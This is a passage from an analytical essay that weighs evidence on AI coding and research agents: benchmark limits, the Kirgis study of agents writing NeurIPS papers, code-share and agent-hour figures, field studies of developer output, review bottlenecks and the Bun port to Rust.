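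Reynolds's argument doesn't rule out broad conclusions. Researchers can support them by testing each connection the conclusions depend on. A general index that predicts results on other benchmarks is evidence of a connection between tests. A claim about the total supply of engineering intelligence also needs evidence connecting tests to jobs, for every kind of engineering work it includes.

### AI agents as researchers

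*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skill at research engineering carries over to research. AI agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data differs from the data a model usually receives. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

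The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. In a survey before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped theirs after weak experiments on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents had an AI reviewer that never accepted a draft, and they responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with more than half of their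 model budgets unspent.

GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own harness, repeated many of these failures on the question about tables. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, by spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They have released their reviews and many of the records so that others can check their interpretation. The rejections were clear enough that reviewer bias probably doesn't explain them. The agents might still do better on less ambitious questions, and it is unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research of this kind, since developers can achieve a lot by improving measurable results.

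METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's report on METR's November update. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate report on Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier rate. But it warned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

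### When tests understate ability

Narrow tests can also make AI look worse than it is. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 points with a different harness, and the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified can reject correct solutions. Kirgis and colleagues mention another coding benchmark on which testers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time was up. In their own pilot runs, Opus 4.8 without its reasoning mode wrote papers too poor to send to the reviewers.

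Low scores can also go out of date within months. In June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cited the best entry in a 2025 competition, which solved 24% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and argued that a system could surpass educated adults in knowledge yet remain near the bottom in the new kinds of reasoning that ARC-AGI tests. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% on the next version of the test under the standard harness. The argument still holds in principle, but ARC-AGI is no longer a good example of it.

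Concluding from a score of 0.50% that models can't learn is the same kind of mistake as concluding from 99.9% that they can learn anything. A failure shows only that one model failed with a particular harness and budget. Repeated failures with different models and harnesses are stronger evidence, which is why the second run by Kirgis and colleagues matters. They plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

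## How much software AI supplies in practice

Companies and economists have tried to measure how much working software AI adds when engineers use it every day, which tests of single models don't show. Their measures range from the hours that agents run to the number of programs that reach users. AI's contribution looks largest in the measures of input and smallest in the measures of finished software.

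### The share of code that AI writes

Companies most often report the share of their new code that AI writes. Google reports 75% and Anthropic over 80%. Snap's chief executive put it at 65% in April 2026, when the company laid off about 1,000 people, according to *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*.

Such figures depend on what a company counts as written by AI, for example whether it includes lines that AI drafted and an engineer then edited. Boris Cherny's earlier figure for Anthropic was "pretty much 100%", which is hard to reconcile with 80% unless the two measure different things.

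Estimates from public code are lower, though they cover different programmers and earlier dates. *Who is using AI to code?* used a program trained to recognise AI-written functions, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Demirer and colleagues counted only the work signed by one tool, Claude Code. By early 2026, it had signed over 5% of all commits (saved sets of changes) in public projects on GitHub. This almost certainly undercounts AI's work, because developers often submit it under their own names.

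Even an accurate figure for the share of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much more software there is. If AI writes a share s of the code and people keep writing as much as before, the total grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s), which is 5 when s is 80%. But people usually write less once AI writes more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that labelled about 90% of its pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting) as AI-authored by April 2026. If the engineers had kept writing as much as before, the number of pull requests would have grown tenfold, but it roughly doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month per active developer. Only about 4 of those 44.3 were not labelled as AI-authored, so AI had taken over most of the writing that people used to do.

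### Hours that agents run

A second measure compares the time agents spend running with the time people spend working. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, the agents ran for fewer hours than the people worked.

At that ratio, agents account for 76% of the combined hours. However, like other counts of agent hours, OpenAI's figure includes time agents spend without making progress. The ratio also covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so it doesn't measure software engineering alone.

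OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably speed up less than these figures suggest. Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the text the agents wrote was high-level planning.

An agent that needed one short correction may still have done nearly all of the task, so the interventions don't support Tunguz's conclusion that agents working through the night deliver only half of what their hours suggest. But OpenAI's figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out the hours that agents spent on failures. Converting the 3.1 workdays into an amount of finished work requires knowing both how much of each task the agents did and how long they spent on failures.

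Spending on AI is just as poor a guide to output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same period, so spending per pull request rose about twelvefold.

### Hours of human work in the result

A more informative measure would be how long people would have needed without AI to produce what they made with it. Epoch AI estimated this for work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, whose code is public. Three AI models read each accepted pull request and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to write the same change alone and without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and added up the hours for each day one of 41 core contributors worked.

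In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these days contained more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work, which no engineer could do in a day. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, but that was only two days out of 101. The third quarter of 2025 is a better baseline because it covers 422 days, and its share was 0.7%. Between that quarter and the second quarter of 2026, the share of days with at least 12 hours' worth of work rose from 7% to 25%.

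Epoch treats these hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI wouldn't have built the same things. For example, an engineer might ask AI for tests that would take 20 hours to write by hand. Without AI, she would have spent three hours writing only the most important ones. The method counts 20 hours, although AI saved her at most three and gave her some extra, less valuable tests.

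The estimates could be wrong for other reasons. For the typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also spread each pull request's hours evenly over the days its author saved changes, so an engineer who worked all week but saved changes only on Friday would appear to have done the whole week's work that day.

### From lines of code to releases

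Demirer and colleagues (NBER working paper 35275) tracked software further along the path to its users. Their study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a finished pull request. The table shows how much each measure had risen 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted the tools.

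| Measure | Autocomplete only | All three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 30% |

The last column is the sum of the effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated separately for each generation, so it doesn't describe one group of developers who adopted all three. They compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Non-adopters from the same year would have been an unreliable comparison because many of them may have used AI privately.

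Developers might adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. Interactive agents raised commits by 109%, so a busy period can explain only a small part of that increase.

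These percentages overstate the growth in total output, because each developer counts equally and the least active ones gained most. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, and by 62% in the most active quarter, who had averaged 20.7. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier commits gives an increase of about 70% instead of 109%, and the weighted figure is the right one for estimating how much software AI supplies.

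The number of releases still doesn't show whether anyone uses the software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat between 2024 and 2025, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not be finding the good ones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and their data leave out software that companies write for their own use.

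*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers that kind of work. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells tools for tracking engineering teams, and include 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security and legal approval took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton used these differences to compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all.

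After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. To measure output, Chen and Stratton counted completed tasks and projects in the firms' planning software. Both rose slightly, but the increases could have been due to chance. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks didn't get longer, according to a model that predicted how much time an engineer would need for each.

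The gains in code are much smaller than in the GitHub study, partly because Chen and Stratton measured the effect on whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools. If half of a firm's engineers use agents and write 40% more code, the firm writes about 20% more. But including the other engineers lowers the measured gain in output too, so it can't explain why output rose less than code.

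### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Large gains in coding can have small effects on output because engineers do many other things. If coding takes a share p of the work and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s).

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, those 40 hours shrink to 4 and the project takes 64 hours. The team finishes projects 100 ÷ 64 ≈ 1.56 times as fast, even if AI writes every line. If the code appeared instantly, the project would still take 60 hours.

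*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* cites a 2019 review in which coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time, depending on the study. The possible gain depends heavily on where in that range a team falls:

| Coding's share of the work | Coding ten times faster | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.09 times | 1.10 times |
| 40% | 1.56 times | 1.67 times |
| 61% | 2.22 times | 2.56 times |

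The calculation assumes that engineers can spend the hours they save on the rest of the work, and that that work doesn't grow. If the extra code adds 15 hours of checking, the 100-hour project takes 79 hours and the gain falls to 1.27 times.

Demirer and colleagues make the opposite assumption about the saved hours. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with a fixed amount of effort. They fitted the model to the results for autocomplete and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This elasticity measures how easily one input can make up for a lack of another. At 0, extra code would be useless without extra effort at the next stage, and a very high value would mean that code could replace that effort almost completely. With the fitted values, multiplying the output of one stage by A multiplies the output of the next by

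(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.55 times as many files, close to the observed 1.51. With an unlimited supply of code, the first term disappears and the formula predicts only 1.59 times as many files. Applying the formula at each later stage gives about 9% more releases in both cases. So if AI helped only with writing lines of code, increasing them more than 3.28-fold would add almost no releases.

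Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and real engineers do move their time to wherever it is needed. The model also underestimates the effect of agents, which raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than a tool that only wrote code could have. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help at later stages, and that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process as AI improves.

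### Code review under pressure

In many firms, the bottleneck is code review. Suppose a firm's engineers write 100 changes a week and its reviewers can check at most 110. If AI raises the number of changes to 130, the firm can release only 10% more, and the review queue grows by 20 every week. Chen and Stratton found signs of this after firms adopted agents. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of the changes.

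He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests made by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026 at a company that largely avoided the problem. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity, measured in accepted pull requests, within twelve months. The company paid for AI tools without limits.

The number per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level in the tenth month. AI may not have caused all of that increase, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same month. This gave their main estimate, 1.46 times the earlier level. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate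 an effect that grows as developers use the tools more.

The developers probably did produce more, although pull requests come before the stages where Demirer and colleagues found the largest losses. When a company makes the number of pull requests a target, employees can raise it without doing more, for instance by splitting each change into several small ones. But the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Developers also worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

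The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI system reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. When people reviewed AI-authored changes, approval took about 20% longer than for other changes of similar size by the same developer.

Engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence that the company could drop part of its human review without an immediate fall in quality. It doesn't rule out slower damage, because He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code was to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

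### Whether the human share can shrink

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models won't automate deciding and delivering, because both require a deep understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings, and because somebody has to answer for the result. As evidence, they note that US employment of software engineers is still growing. Federal Reserve economists estimate that this growth is about 3 percentage points a year slower than it would have been without AI. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff.

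Employment is weak evidence about what AI can do, because cheaper software can increase demand for software and the engineers who make it. The argument about accountability is stronger, but it doesn't show how many hours accountability requires. The head of a firm is accountable for thousands of changes she never reads. At the company studied by He and colleagues, people stopped reviewing about a fifth of all pull requests within two years, and somebody there is still accountable for the product.

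One large project suggests how small the human share of the work can get. Jarred Sumner had written Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, mostly in the programming language Zig. In 2026, he used Claude to translate it into Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days with one supervising engineer.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner divided the work among four copies of the project, with 16 Claude agents on each, and barred the agents from running slow commands. They translated all the files in about two days, putting each commit through two further AI reviews for faults before saving it. None of the translated code compiled at first, meaning that the computer couldn't yet turn it into a working program. Claude then fixed about 1,600 errors in roughly 12 hours.

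Reading the original code alone would take one person about 33 working weeks at an illustrative 400 lines an hour, so nobody could have reviewed this work in the usual way. Yet *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Claude Code has run on the port since a version released on 17 June, and that Claude Code then started 10% faster on Linux but "otherwise, barely anyone noticed". The programmer Willison (2026) found a version of Bun newer than any official release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim.

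Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a Claude model not yet available to the public. The project also suited AI unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, so most decisions had been made before the port began. The agents could translate many files separately, which avoided much of the coordination behind Brooks's law. Sumner had also worked on Bun since 2021, so he had the understanding that Narayanan and Kapoor consider essential.

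Bun is therefore good evidence that people can do far less of the writing and checking when they can specify the result precisely, but it offers little evidence about deciding what to build. It also shows that lines of code can greatly overstate how much new software users get, since half a million translated lines gave them roughly the program they already had.

The bottleneck formula implies that speeding up the rest of the work now saves more time than speeding up coding further. In the 100-hour project, once coding is ten times faster, making it instant saves only 4 more hours. If AI instead halved the other 60 hours, the project would take 34 hours and the team would work 2.9 times as fast as without AI. So the results of the field studies could change quickly if AI starts to save time in review and planning. In all three studies, the data on developers' own work end by April 2026, before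 most engineers could use the model behind the Bun port.

### What AI supplies more of

AI already supplies more than people on some of these measures. It writes most of the code at several companies, and in OpenAI's research organisation, agents run for more hours than people work. Neither fact supports the same claim about software engineering worldwide, because these companies adopted AI unusually early and heavily.

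For finished software, we can measure AI's contribution as the share that would be missing without it. If AI multiplies output by m, that share is 1 − 1 ÷ m, which is more than half only when output more than doubles.

| Result | Output compared with no AI | Share that depends on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed work, highest increase Chen and Stratton can't rule out | 1.12 times | 11% |
| Releases, Demirer and colleagues | 1.30 times | 23% |
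| Pull requests, He and colleagues' main estimate | 1.46 times | 32% |
| Pull requests, He and colleagues' raw increase | 2.09 times | 52% |

AI's share is above half only in the last row. That figure comes from one company, which is a favourable case, and it depends on attributing the whole increase to AI and counting proposed changes instead of finished products. The evidence therefore supports the claim that in some firms AI writes more code than people do, but not that it supplies more finished software.

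A team that works 1.56 times as fast with AI would lose 36% of its output without it. Without people, the team would lose nearly all of its output, because nobody would choose the projects or approve the releases. These two shares add up to well over 100%, so they can't be parts of one total. They would be only if AI and people could do the same work independently, which is the assumption behind a headcount of digital workers.
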